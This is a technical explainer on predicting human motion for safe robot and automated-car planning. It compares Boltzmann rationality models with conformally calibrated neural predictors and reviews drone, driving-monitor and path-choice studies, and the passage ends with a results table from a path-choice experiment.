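# Predicting people for safe robots and cars: models of human rationality against learned predictors with calibrated error bounds

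## Two ways to predict people and what each promises about safety

Human motion prediction is the branch of robotics that forecasts where people near a machine will be over the next few seconds. Automated cars at crossings, delivery robots on pavements and small indoor drones rely on it because they must commit to a path before the people around them have finished moving. Any claim that such a machine is safe depends partly on the forecast.

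Engineers often predict what people will do in one of two ways. A *rationality model* assumes that people choose actions, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise a reward, so predicting someone means working out what reward she is pursuing. A *black-box predictor*, usually a neural network, maps past motion to future motion without an explicit theory of why people act. Either can support a numerical safety guarantee, but "99% safe" means something different in each case.

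### The planning problem

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, give a clean statement of what the robot has to solve. Let $x_R$ be the robot's position and $x_H$ the person's. The designers fix a keep-out set $\mathcal{K}$ of joint positions, meaning pairs $(x_R, x_H)$ that must not occur together. The planner then looks for the cheapest path to the goal that satisfies

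$$P\big(\exists\, \tau \in \{t,\dots,T\} : (x_R^\tau, x_H^\tau) \in \mathcal{K}\big) \le P_{\text{th}}.$$

In words, the probability that the robot and the person come too close at any moment between now and time $T$ must stay below a threshold. The paper's running example is a drone that flies at up to 0.25 m/s in a room where someone walks at about 1 m/s. The keep-out set contains every pair of positions that puts the drone inside a 0.3 m square centred on the walker, at any height. The threshold is 1%.

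Requiring zero collision probability could keep a drone from moving at all, because a forecast may give some small probability to a great many positions and the drone would have to avoid them all. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between safety and "liveness", the robot's ability to get things done, and they leave the choice of threshold to the designers or operators. Replanning eases the tradeoff a little. In *model predictive control*, the robot plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again, so it can soon update its forecast with a new observation. But every new plan still needs a forecast of $x_H$.

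### Why not assume the worst?

One method that needs almost no theory of people is to compute every position the person could reach and keep the robot out of all of them. Control engineers call these positions the *forward reachable set*. For someone who can walk at 1 m/s in any direction, the set is a disc whose radius grows by a metre each second, so after three seconds it covers about 28 square metres. The floor in the drone example measures 3.66 m on each side, or about 13 square metres. A person who starts in the middle can reach any point of it within 2.6 seconds, so by then the set covers the whole floor and leaves the drone nowhere to go.

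The trouble comes from the calculation's assumptions about people. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) describes the person in such a set as an "adversarial, goalless agent", but few pedestrians are adversarial or goalless. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes*, Söderlund, Jiang and colleagues (2023) describe a case in which a pedestrian on a zebra crossing has a reachable set so large that neither of two approaching automated vehicles can proceed.

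A related failure is the freezing robot problem, in which the planner judges every path unsafe and the robot stops or makes pointless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) argues that large uncertainty is only part of the cause. Even a planner given each person's exact path can freeze when people walk shoulder to shoulder, because it doesn't account for them making room for the robot.

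Worst-case reasoning can also be less crude than the disc suggests. In *HumanHalo*, Schaefer, Oleynikova and colleagues (2025) compute the positions a person's body could reach and those a drone could reach, but they let the two sets overlap. Their planner forbids only a first move after which *all* of the drone's reachable positions lie inside the person's set, since from there no later move is certain to avoid a collision. A learned forecast of the person's motion steers the drone towards useful positions but does not affect the safety constraint. They report that the drone avoided collisions without excessive caution, even when the forecast was poor. The guarantee also holds only if people stay within assumed limits on speed and acceleration, the drone moves exactly as its linear model predicts, and the sensors locate the person's joints without error.

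### The Boltzmann model

Planners that work with a collision probability need to know which of the reachable positions are likely. The commonest rationality model, the *Boltzmann model* (also called the noisily rational model), makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value to the person:

$$P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x_H, u_H; \theta)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x_H, \tilde u; \theta)}}.$$

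Here $u_H$ is an action, such as a step in some direction, and $\theta$ is what the person wants. $Q$ is the value of taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The *rationality coefficient* $\beta$ sets how strongly the modelled person favours better actions. When $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and in the limit of infinite $\beta$ she always picks the best action.

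In the drone example, $Q$ is minus the sum of the step's length and the straight-line distance left to the walker's goal. If the goal is five metres away, a one-metre step towards it has value $-1-4=-5$, and a one-metre step directly away has value $-1-6=-7$. The model makes the step towards the goal $e^{2\beta}$ times as likely as the step away. The two steps are equally likely at $\beta=0$, while the step towards the goal is about 7 times as likely at $\beta=1$ and about 400 times as likely at $\beta=3$.

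One route to the exponential in the Boltzmann model starts with R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*, which proposed that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Each option then has a fixed positive weight, and people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. Writing the weight as $e^{\beta Q}$ gives the Boltzmann model. Dividing the probability of option $a$ by that of option $b$ cancels the sum in the denominator and leaves $e^{\beta(Q_a - Q_b)}$, which does not depend on any third option. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count this independence among the model's appealing properties, though it causes problems when several options are nearly identical.

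Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, take a different route, by way of maximum entropy. Suppose a modeller knows only that a person falls short of the best available reward by $\epsilon$ on average. Many distributions over her choices fit that fact. The maximum-entropy principle picks the one that adds no further information, which means maximising $-\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$ subject to $\sum_c p(c) = 1$ and $\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) = \max_c r(c) - \epsilon$. With multipliers $\lambda$ and $\beta$ for the two constraints, the optimum satisfies

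$$-\log p(c) - 1 + \lambda + \beta\, r(c) = 0,$$

and therefore $p(c) \propto e^{\beta r(c)}$. The shortfall $\epsilon$ fixes $\beta$: the more reward the person gives up on average, the lower the coefficient.

This derivation gives the guess that assumes the least when a modeller knows only one average, but it is not evidence that people's departures from the best action have this shape. Fisac and colleagues cite work in econometrics and cognitive science to support the claim that utility maximisation describes people well. Tan and colleagues reply that people deviate *systematically*, through framing effects and loss aversion, for example, and that adding noise to a maximiser does not reproduce those patterns. How much this matters for someone crossing a room, where the reward may depend on little more than keeping the walk short, is an empirical question.

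### Inferring the reward

The formula needs a reward, and someone has to supply it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring the reward that a person is pursuing from her observed behaviour. With the Boltzmann model in hand this is an application of Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid u_H, x_H) \propto P(u_H \mid x_H; \beta, \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

Suppose the walker has two possible goals, five metres to her left and five metres to her right, and the robot initially considers them equally likely. She takes a one-metre step to the left. At $\beta=1$, that step is 7.4 times as likely under the left goal as under the right (the two denominators are equal by symmetry), so the probability of the left goal rises from 50% to 88%. At $\beta=3$, it would rise to 99.8%. The coefficient therefore controls both how closely the forecast follows the direct path and how quickly the robot's probabilities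 shift toward one goal.

For more complex rewards, a full Bayesian update is often intractable, so researchers instead find the single reward that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. Trautman describes early uses of this approach by Brian Ziebart and colleagues, who learned taxi drivers' decisions from large volumes of driving data, and then learned how office workers walk so that a robot could stay out of their way. The reward may itself be a neural network, but the model still assumes that people maximise it, so the model is not entirely a black box.

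The planner uses the reward to calculate a collision probability. It applies the formula at the person's current position, simulates each possible action, and repeats this from every position she might then occupy. This gives a probability distribution over her position on the floor at each future moment. The planner then adds up the probabilities of the positions where she would collide with the planned path and compares the total with the threshold.

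### The black box and its measured errors

A black-box predictor forecasts what people will do without modelling their reward. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. It takes the pedestrians' recorded tracks up to now and predicts their positions at the following steps. These predictions come with no indication of how wrong they might be, and Lindemann and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast can then lead to an unsafe decision.

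*Conformal prediction* gives a learned predictor a calibrated error bound. The engineer keeps some recordings out of training (the *calibration set*), runs the predictor on them and measures how far each forecast lands from where the person went. She then picks a distance large enough to cover the desired share of those errors, with a small allowance for the finite number of recordings. She draws a circle of that radius, the *prediction region*, around every new forecast, and the robot stays out of it. The region's *coverage* is the probability that it contains the person's actual position.

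### What each promise depends on

Written out in full, both promises are conditional:

- Rationality model: if the person behaves as the model says, the collision probability is at most $p$.
- Calibrated black box: if new encounters resemble the calibration encounters, the region contains the person with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

A robot that stays outside the region also keeps its collision probability at or below $\varepsilon$, so the two conclusions are close, but they hold under different conditions. The rationality model's condition concerns why this person acts, and the calibrated predictor's concerns how the data were collected.

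Calibration examples "resemble" a new case, in the precise sense, if they are *exchangeable* with it, meaning that shuffling them all together would leave their joint probability unchanged. Lindemann and colleagues assume something slightly stronger, that every recorded trajectory is an independent draw from the distribution that the robot will meet. They consider this a mild assumption for automated driving, where pedestrian data are available. Their coverage guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. A poor network makes large errors on the calibration set and so gets large circles, which may well freeze the robot.

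A poor rationality model gives no such warning. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) simulate a robot whose model allows a walker only two goals, while she heads for a third point midway between them. The Bayesian forecast puts too little probability on the ground straight ahead of her, and the robot and walker collide. This is *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the model's parameters can represent what the person is doing. The planner can keep computing an acceptable collision probability until impact. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that "any theoretical guarantee is tied to the model it is based on".

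For the calibrated predictor, the corresponding danger is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the data and those met in use. Error bounds calibrated on a quiet campus are not guaranteed to hold outside a football ground. In principle, a rationality model handles such changes better, because the designer can set a new doorway as the person's goal without recording anyone walking to it.

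Both papers also assume that the person does not react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues state this explicitly. Lindemann and colleagues assume that the robot's actions don't change the distribution of pedestrian trajectories, which they expect to be approximately true for a car that drives conservatively. If Trautman is right that people in crowds make room for one another, the assumption fails in crowds, where robots most need help. A distribution shift that the robot itself causes is an *interaction shift*.

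### When a person may do one of several things

A woman stands at a zebra crossing as a car approaches. She may wait or cross. Each possibility is a *mode*, and behaviour with more than one mode is *multi-modal*. Suppose that in three seconds she will be either at the kerb or three metres into the road, give or take half a metre. If similar pedestrians wait and cross equally often, a network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict that she is a metre and a half into the road, where almost nobody stops. A circle around that point needs a radius of two metres to cover both possibilities, giving an area of 12.6 square metres, while two circles of half-metre radius, one for each mode, would have a total area of 1.6 square metres.

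A 95% coverage guarantee can hold even if the predictor fails for every pedestrian who steps into the road. Suppose that 95 pedestrians in 100 wait at the kerb and five cross. A prediction region drawn tightly around the kerb contains everyone who waits and no one who crosses. Its *marginal coverage*, measured over all pedestrians, is 95%, but its *conditional coverage*, measured only over those who cross, is zero.

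A rationality model puts separate peaks of probability in the right places if the designer has given it a goal at each kerb. It has no peak for a pedestrian who turns round to fetch a dropped glove. Söderlund and colleagues still use reachable sets, but they sort past pedestrian tracks by mode and compute a separate, smaller set for each. Their proof that the set covers every possible position assumes that the tracks are labelled correctly and that a classifier correctly identifies the pedestrian's current mode, so the guarantee no longer holds if the classifier mistakes someone about to cross for someone waiting.

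Engineers can combine a theory of people with a measured error, because conformal prediction works with any predictor, including a Boltzmann model. They run the model on the calibration encounters, measure its errors, and use those to draw the predicted region. Coverage then depends on new encounters resembling the calibration ones, and a good model of what people want makes the regions smaller. Bansal and colleagues combine a rationality model with worst-case reasoning. They use the model only to discard very unlikely actions, treat the rest as equally possible, and compute the reachable set from those. In their two-goal example, that set includes the ground straight ahead of the walker, so the robot goes around her.

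## A drone flying around a walking person

Fisac and colleagues treat the Boltzmann model's rationality coefficient $\beta$ as a running measure of how well the robot's model fits a person, whereas most users of the Boltzmann model treat it as a fact about the person. They call this measure *model confidence*. When the walker in their drone experiment does something very unlikely under the model, the drone lowers $\beta$ and its forecast of her next few seconds spreads out. $\beta$ rises again and the forecast narrows when she heads straight for a goal in the model.

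This reading suits robots because people often have good reasons that a robot can't see. Someone who walks around a coffee spill is acting sensibly, but her path looks erratic to a drone with no spill on its map. The drone only has to detect that its forecasts have become poor, without knowing about the spill, and it can do this by updating a single number, which is quick enough to do in flight.

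### What one sidestep does to beta

Suppose the walker is 4 m from her goal and can step one metre towards it, left, right or directly away. As before, the value of a step is minus the sum of its length and the distance then left to the goal, so a step towards the goal has value $-1-3=-4$. A sidestep leaves her $\sqrt{17}\approx 4.12$ m from the goal, so its value is about $-5.12$, and a step back has value $-6$. The Boltzmann formula turns these values into probabilities:

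| Step | Value | Probability at $\beta=0.05$ | Probability at $\beta=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −4 | 0.263 | 0.99997 |
| Left | −5.12 | 0.249 | 0.000013 |
| Right | −5.12 | 0.249 | 0.000013 |
| Away | −6 | 0.238 | 0.000000002 |

After each observed step, the drone applies Bayes' rule to its probability $b(\beta)$ for each candidate value:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) \propto P(\text{observed step} \mid \beta)\; b_{\text{old}}(\beta).$$

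With the two values in the table, one sidestep favours the low value by about 19,000 to 1. A step towards the goal favours the high value by only 3.8 to 1, because even a random walker takes that step about a quarter of the time. Cancelling one sidestep therefore takes seven or eight steps towards the goal. The drone loses confidence much faster than it regains it, which is probably the right way round. Fisac and colleagues also let the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so that old steps count for less and one odd movement doesn't make the drone overcautious for the rest of the flight.

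Their system keeps about ten values of $\beta$, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, because updating a continuous range would take too long. The intermediate values make the response less abrupt. Suppose the ten values run from 0.05 to 10 and start out equally likely. One sidestep cuts the combined probability of the three highest from 30% to about 2%. It barely changes the relative probabilities of the lowest few, because a sidestep is about as likely as any other step under each of them. If the walker is 4 m from her goal, the sidestep lowers the forecast probability of a step straight towards it from 58% to 39%.

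The drone can infer the person's destination along with $\beta$ by keeping a joint probability over $\beta$ and a list of places that people often visit. A joint update is impractical for a model with many more parameters, such as a neural-network reward, so Fisac and colleagues suggest keeping one running estimate of those parameters and updating only $\beta$. A falling $\beta$ can then be a sign that the parameters need re-estimating.

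### From a forecast to a flight plan

When the drone forecasts the walker's positions over the next few seconds, it averages over the values of $\beta$ in proportion to their probabilities.

The drone's own position is uncertain too. Its planner treats it as a point that can move in any direction at up to 0.25 m/s, but a real quadcopter has to tilt before it accelerates and may be hit by a gust of wind. Engineers often allow for this by adding a rough safety margin around obstacles. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for calculating that margin.

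The calculation models a chase in which the planner's simplified point moves to escape a detailed model of the drone, while the wind hinders the drone as much as its assumed limits allow. The largest possible gap between them is the *tracking error bound*. The solution also gives a controller that keeps the real drone within this bound. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2021), in a longer paper also called *FaSTrack*, explain that engineers can solve this game before the flight, without knowing where the obstacles are, because only the relative position of the drone and the point matters. If the drone can't keep up with the point indefinitely, the method gives a bound that grows with time by a known amount.

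The bound for Fisac and colleagues' quadcopter is a box of width $\mathcal{E}_x$ and depth $\mathcal{E}_y$. The drone could hit the walker if she is anywhere inside a rectangle of $(0.3+\mathcal{E}_x)$ by $(0.3+\mathcal{E}_y)$ metres centred on the drone's planned position. The planner adds up the forecast probability of her being inside that rectangle and rejects the position if the total exceeds 1%. Planners that grow a tree of possible paths can then drop every path that passes through the rejected position.

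The guarantee therefore covers the drone's worst-case motion, as long as the wind stays within its limits and the detailed model of the drone is right. All of the allowed 1% risk then comes from the forecast of the walker.

### Forty-eight recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues used infrared motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people. They then simulated a quadcopter flying to a goal while each recording played, and compared three versions of the drone, one that kept $\beta$ at 0.05, one that kept it at 10 and one that inferred it. They measured the drone's travel time and its closest horizontal distance to the walker.

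| Setting | Closest distance | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks straight to a goal in the model | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| The person walks around a coffee spill that the model lacks | Inferred $\beta$ kept further away than either fixed value | Inferred $\beta$ was faster than either fixed value |
| The person visits two goals in the model, then one that it lacks | Similar for all three | Inferred $\beta$ was several seconds faster |

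The paper shows the distances and times as box plots, and the only effect size given in its text is "several seconds". The spill setting best supports inferring $\beta$, because the drone became both safer and faster. In the missing-goal setting, the drone got faster but kept no more distance from the walker.

But the comparison includes only two fixed values of $\beta$, which the paper describes as opposite ends of a spectrum. Without an intermediate fixed value, such as 1, it's hard to know how much of the benefit comes from adapting $\beta$ and how much from avoiding a bad constant.

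The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the drone. This matches the paper's assumption that the walker ignores it, so the test can't show what happens when that assumption fails. A person near a real drone might make the flight safer by stepping aside, or less predictable by stopping to stare.

The 48 walks are also too few to confirm a 1% collision rate. Even if none had ended in a collision, a true rate of 6% would be compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 collision-free runs, which would have to be representative of the encounters the drone will have in use.

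In a demonstration, Fisac and colleagues also flew a small Crazyflie quadcopter around a person. Bajcsy (2022), in *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a later demonstration with two drones and two walkers. The system forecast each walker separately, so the forecasts widened when the two people walked around each other. One drone waited for a walker to pass, and both drones continued once the forecasts had narrowed.

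### How much the 1% certifies

The safety constraint limits the probability of a collision at *any* moment of a plan. An exact calculation would need the joint probability of the walker's positions at every moment, which takes too long in flight. Fisac and colleagues substitute the largest probability at any single moment:

$$P_{\text{coll}}^{t:T} \approx \max_{\tau \in \{t,\dots,T\}} P\big(x_H^\tau \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R^\tau)\big),$$

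where $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{E}}(x_R^\tau)$ is the rectangle around the drone's planned position.

Suppose a plan has ten moments, each with a 0.9% probability of collision. The planner accepts the plan because the maximum is 0.9%. That is also the correct probability for the whole plan if the same possible walk causes the collision at all ten moments, but if a different walk causes the collision at each moment, the correct probability is 9%. Treating the moments as independent would give 8.6%, but Fisac and colleagues reject this approach as unrealistic and too conservative, because a person's position at one moment strongly constrains her position at the next.

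They are right about the correlation, but the maximum is a *lower* bound on the collision probability, and a certificate needs an upper bound. Adding the ten probabilities would give one, but the planner would then reject many reasonable plans.

The authors concede that their approximation "will err on the side of optimism", but they reply that the drone keeps replanning, so it can abandon a plan that once looked safe if the estimated risk rises. Replanning is sensible engineering but a weaker defence of the 1% figure. It works only if the estimate rises while the drone can still get out of the way, and this drone flies at a quarter of the person's walking speed. The threshold also applies separately to each plan, so it doesn't limit the risk over a whole flight.

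Because the planner compares its forecast with a fixed threshold, more uncertainty about a person doesn't automatically make it more careful. If the drone had no idea where the person would be, it would spread her probability evenly over the 3.66 m square floor. A 0.3 m square would then contain only 0.67% of the probability, which is under the 1% threshold, so the drone could fly anywhere. The tracking error bound enlarges the square, and the probability passes 1% once each side exceeds about 0.37 m. Even so, spreading out the probability may help explain why the drone with $\beta$ fixed at 0.05 flew closer to people walking around the spill than the drone that inferred $\beta$.

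### The goal that the model lacks

Elsewhere Fisac and colleagues explain that updating $\beta$ adjusts the variance of the forecast. This helps when someone swerves briefly on her way to a known goal, but much less when she is going somewhere else.

If the walker whose modelled goal is 4 m ahead is really heading for a door 4 m to her left, the model has no goal at her destination. Even with $\beta$ already down to 0.05, it gives each further step to the left a probability of just under a quarter, so the probability of four in a row is about 0.4%. The forecast probability that she will be back where she started after four steps is about 14%. Low $\beta$ describes someone who chooses a new direction at random with every step, but a person walking to a door keeps going in the same direction.

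With one-second steps, a drone with a 1% threshold could plan to be at the door in four seconds. A second later the walker is a metre closer, the probability that she reaches the door in three more steps is about 1.5%, and the drone must replan. Replanning does help here, as the authors claim, and it leaves the drone three seconds, in which it can fly 75 cm. Shorter steps would make the forecast worse, because the same straight walk would require more random choices in a row to come out the same way.

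If the model had a second goal at the door, it would shift most of the probability there once the person took a step or two to the left, and the drone could keep a high $\beta$ and forecast the whole walk correctly. Without that goal, the forecast lacks a *mode* at the door, and lowering $\beta$ can't create one because it only flattens the existing peak.

*Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm* (2025) also uses a list of possible goals for a related problem, forecasting where a remote operator will steer a machine. For each location, it keeps the highest probability reached at any moment, much as Fisac and colleagues do for collisions. It sums over the goals separately along each spatial axis and then multiplies the results. Two goals at opposite corners of a room would therefore also produce peaks at the other two corners, where there is no goal.

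### Using the model only to rule actions out

Bansal and colleagues rely less on the model, because they use it only to discard very unlikely actions before they compute a reachable set. The same five researchers addressed the problem again in *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (2021).

At every step, the method allows any action whose probability is above a threshold $\delta$. As the robot's estimate of the walker's goal changes along each imagined path, the method recalculates which actions qualify. It doesn't multiply the probabilities of successive steps together, so even when she is on her way to the door, four steps to the left are inside the reachable set if each one is above the threshold.

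The set is guaranteed to contain every position the person can reach through actions that have probability at least $\delta$ given what she really wants, provided that those actions also have probability at least $\delta$ under the robot's current belief. The robot can get the probabilities badly wrong and still meet this condition, as long as it doesn't put any of these actions below $\delta$. In the example with an unmodelled goal midway between two known ones, the robot keeps the step straight ahead even at a fairly high $\delta$ of 0.2.

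A goal missing from the model is harder to handle when it lies behind the person. The model may assign a step backwards such a low probability that the method discards it, and if she takes that step, the predicted set doesn't contain her. Lowering $\delta$ would bring the step back but would also move the set closer to the full worst case.

Bansal and colleagues calculate how long a robot needs to correct a wrong model of a walker. The robot starts with a 90% probability that she is moving at random, when in fact she is walking roughly straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to reach 90% confidence that she is walking straight, depending on how informative her steps are. The slowest case is a walker who keeps veering off by 15 degrees. Bajcsy looks at how quickly a robot can detect that a person is not following its model. On a map of a bookshop, the shortest possible time ranges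 from 0.9 to 2.72 seconds, depending on where the person starts. At a normal walking pace, the person covers roughly one to three metres in that time.

### A safety monitor for merging cars

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) combine an inferred $\beta$ with reachable sets in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*. Their safety monitor is a program that lets a car's planner drive until a collision is about to become unavoidable, then takes over. A traditional monitor works backwards from collisions to find every situation from which the other driver could force a crash whatever the robot car did. Taking over at the edge of that set is safe, but it happens far too often because most drivers aren't trying to crash.

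Their monitor guards only against actions that are plausible under a Boltzmann model of the driver. The model includes whether she tends to yield to the robot car or expects it to yield to her. The monitor infers this role and $\beta$ together from her recent driving, using just three values of $\beta$ (0.1, 1 and 20). When her driving doesn't fit either role, the inferred $\beta$ falls, all her possible manoeuvres become about equally likely under the model, and the monitor goes back to guarding against all of them. Low confidence therefore leads to worst-case caution here, unlike in the drone's forecast.

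Tian and colleagues simulated 20 encounters for each type of driver at a roundabout and on a highway. The table gives the average number of time steps in which the monitor overrode the planner:

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, worst case | Roundabout, with the model | Highway, worst case | Highway, with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
| Follows it noisily | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
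| Distracted, with constant steering and acceleration | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

No encounter in the table ended in a collision. When the researchers removed $\beta$, so that the monitor relied fully on its model, 25% of encounters with the distracted driver at the roundabout ended in a collision. This is more direct evidence for inferring $\beta$ than the drone experiment, because it isolates the effect of the coefficient and measures crashes. The large savings in the first row are less impressive, since the simulated drivers there follow the same kind of model that the monitor uses.

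Tian and colleagues also ran a harder test on recordings of real drivers, replaying 200 encounters between pairs of cars. Their monitor would have intervened less often than the worst-case monitor, but still in some encounters that the human drivers handled themselves, so even with the restricted set it is more cautious than ordinary driving.

### Model confidence for a neural network

A predictor can have an adjustable confidence without a model of what people want. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, adjust the confidence of Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts another driver's steering and acceleration from the road layout and the recent motion of nearby cars. The forecast is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and they replace $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma/\beta$. The forecast is unchanged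 at full confidence, where $\beta$ is 1, and its standard deviation is 5.8 times as large at 0.03, the lowest value they use. They trained a second network in advance to produce the reachable set for any $\beta$, so a collision check takes about 4 milliseconds.

They tested this on two scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. In one, a robot car approaches an intersection at 21 m/s while a stationary car in the rightmost lane begins a U-turn across its path. Trajectron++ predicts that the other car will stay put or move off slowly. With adjustable confidence, the robot car detects the danger 52 m before the stop line and brakes comfortably. Without it, the car detects the danger at 10 m and crashes, because it needs 22 m to stop even under full braking. In the second scene, a driver ignores a stop sign. The robot car detects the danger at 48 m with adjustable confidence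 and at 6 m without it, and the outcomes are the same as in the first scene.

Dividing the covariance by $\beta$ doesn't change the mean, so the forecast still centres on a car that hardly moves. The reachable set includes the U-turn only because it has grown large enough. Nakamura and Bansal chose scenes in which they expected the network to do badly, and tuned the lowest $\beta$ by hand until the car was safe in both. The results show that the method can work, but not how often it would fail elsewhere or brake for no reason in ordinary traffic.

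The safety assurance is also weaker than it may sound. At each moment, the car guards against only the central 7.5% of the probability distribution for steering and for acceleration. When the distribution is at its widest, that range corresponds to the middle 41% of the network's original forecast. The reachable set is still large because it allows the other driver to hold the most extreme permitted steering and acceleration for three seconds, but the method doesn't size the set to contain the other car with a stated probability.

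## People choosing to pass left or right

A person walking down a corridor can pass a pillar on the left or the right. If a robot's Boltzmann model gives the wrong odds for that choice, changing the rationality coefficient $\beta$ may not fix them. Lowering $\beta$ never makes a worse action more likely than a better one, and it doesn't change the odds between equally good ones. Experiments on human choices have found people choosing a worse option more often than a better one, and favoring one of two equally good options.

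### One path on the left and three on the right

Suppose the robot's software considers one path on each side of the pillar, and the two are equally good. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 0.5. If the software adds two more paths on the right, a few centimetres from the first and just as good, each of the four paths gets 0.25. The forecast probability of passing left has halved, although the person and the corridor haven't changed. Choice theorists call this the *duplicates problem*, and *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) opens with much the same example.

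The cause is Luce's independence property, which keeps the odds between the left path and any single path on the right at 1 to 1, so each new path on the right takes probability away from the left. No value of $\beta$ helps, because all four paths have the same reward $R$ and $\beta$ cancels:

$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{\beta R}}{4\,e^{\beta R}} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Real rooms contain a continuum of paths, and Bobu and colleagues point out that some have many more near-copies than others. For example, a path across open floor has far more than a path between two obstacles. If the software samples one path through a gap and 100 equally good ones across the floor, it gives the gap a probability of 0.99%. That is just under the 1% collision threshold in Fisac and colleagues' drone example, so a planner could send a robot into the gap even if half of all walkers use it.

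The problem affects the drone in that example less, because its model scores single steps by the straight-line distance left to the goal, which doesn't depend on the number of routes. The problem is worst for models in which a person chooses among whole paths.

### Dividing by the density of similar paths

Bobu and colleagues' correction, which they call LESS, starts from a rule by the economist Faruk Gul and colleagues. In that rule, a person first chooses an attribute she wants and then chooses among the options that have it. Let $\phi(\xi)$ be the list of features of a path $\xi$, such as its length and its distance from the pillar, and treat each distinct list as one attribute. Then

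$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}}{\sum_{\bar\phi} e^{\beta R(\bar\phi)}} \cdot \frac{1}{n(\xi)},$$

where $n(\xi)$ is the number of paths with exactly the same features as $\xi$. The first factor is a Boltzmann choice among distinct lists, so duplicates count only once. The second divides the result equally among the duplicates.

Two paths in a real room almost never have exactly the same features. $n(\xi)$ would then always be 1, and the formula would turn back into the Boltzmann model. LESS therefore replaces the count with a sum of graded similarities:

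$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{\beta R(\phi(\xi))}}{\int s(\phi(\xi), \phi(\bar\xi))\, d\bar\xi}, \qquad s(x,y) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The integral measures the density of paths around $\xi$ in feature space. In the pillar example, the density is 1 for the left path and 3 for each path on the right. The weights are therefore 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the left path again has a probability of 0.5.

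This works only if the features distinguish left from right. If they include just length and distance from the pillar, a left path and its mirror image on the right have identical features. All four paths then have a density of 4, and the left path's probability returns to 0.25. The designer has to include a feature such as the path's average sideways position, even if the walker doesn't care about it.

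The bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how close two paths must be to count as similar, must also be chosen carefully. If it is tiny, each path is similar only to itself, and if it is huge, all paths are equally similar. In both cases the densities are equal and LESS makes the same predictions as the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues choose $\sigma$ by maximising the likelihood of a sample of paths under the density estimate. As printed, their formula counts each path as a neighbour of itself, so the likelihood grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. A working version must leave out each path's similarity to itself or restrict the range of $\sigma$.

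Economists have an older remedy called *nested logit*. *Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (2024) describes it as drawing a class of similar options first and then an option within that class. For the pillar, the model would draw a side and then a path on that side. If $\mu_1$ is the amount of noise in choosing a side and $\mu_2$ is the amount in choosing a path, the left path has probability $1/(1+3^{\mu_2/\mu_1})$. This probability is 1/4 when the two noise levels are equal and approaches 1/2 as $\mu_2$ shrinks toward zero. But someone has to define the classes, which is easy with one pillar and hard in a crowded station. LESS needs no classes, but it has to compare every sampled path with every other, which takes about a million comparisons for 1,000 paths.

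### What 77 people chose

Bobu and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle and chose one of the paths drawn from a start to a goal. The control group saw one path on the left, its mirror image on the right, and, as an attention check, a worse path through the obstacle. The other group saw the same three paths plus two more on the right, which matched the first right-hand path in colour, number of turns and length. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded three who failed the check, leaving 40 in the control group and 37 in the other.

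The study included a control group because people may prefer one side for their own reasons. In that group, 19 of the 40 people (47.5%) went left, so the odds of choosing the left path over the original right path were 19 to 21, or about 0.905. With three paths on the right, the Boltzmann model predicts that $0.905/(0.905+3)$, or 23%, will go left. LESS predicts that the share will stay at 47.5%. In the second group, 15 of the 37 people (41%) went left.

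| Prediction | Share going left | Chi-square test against the observed 41% | Smallest gap ε that passes, left against right | Smallest gap ε that passes, all four paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 23% | 6.27, p ≈ 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| LESS | 47.5% | 0.72, p = 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

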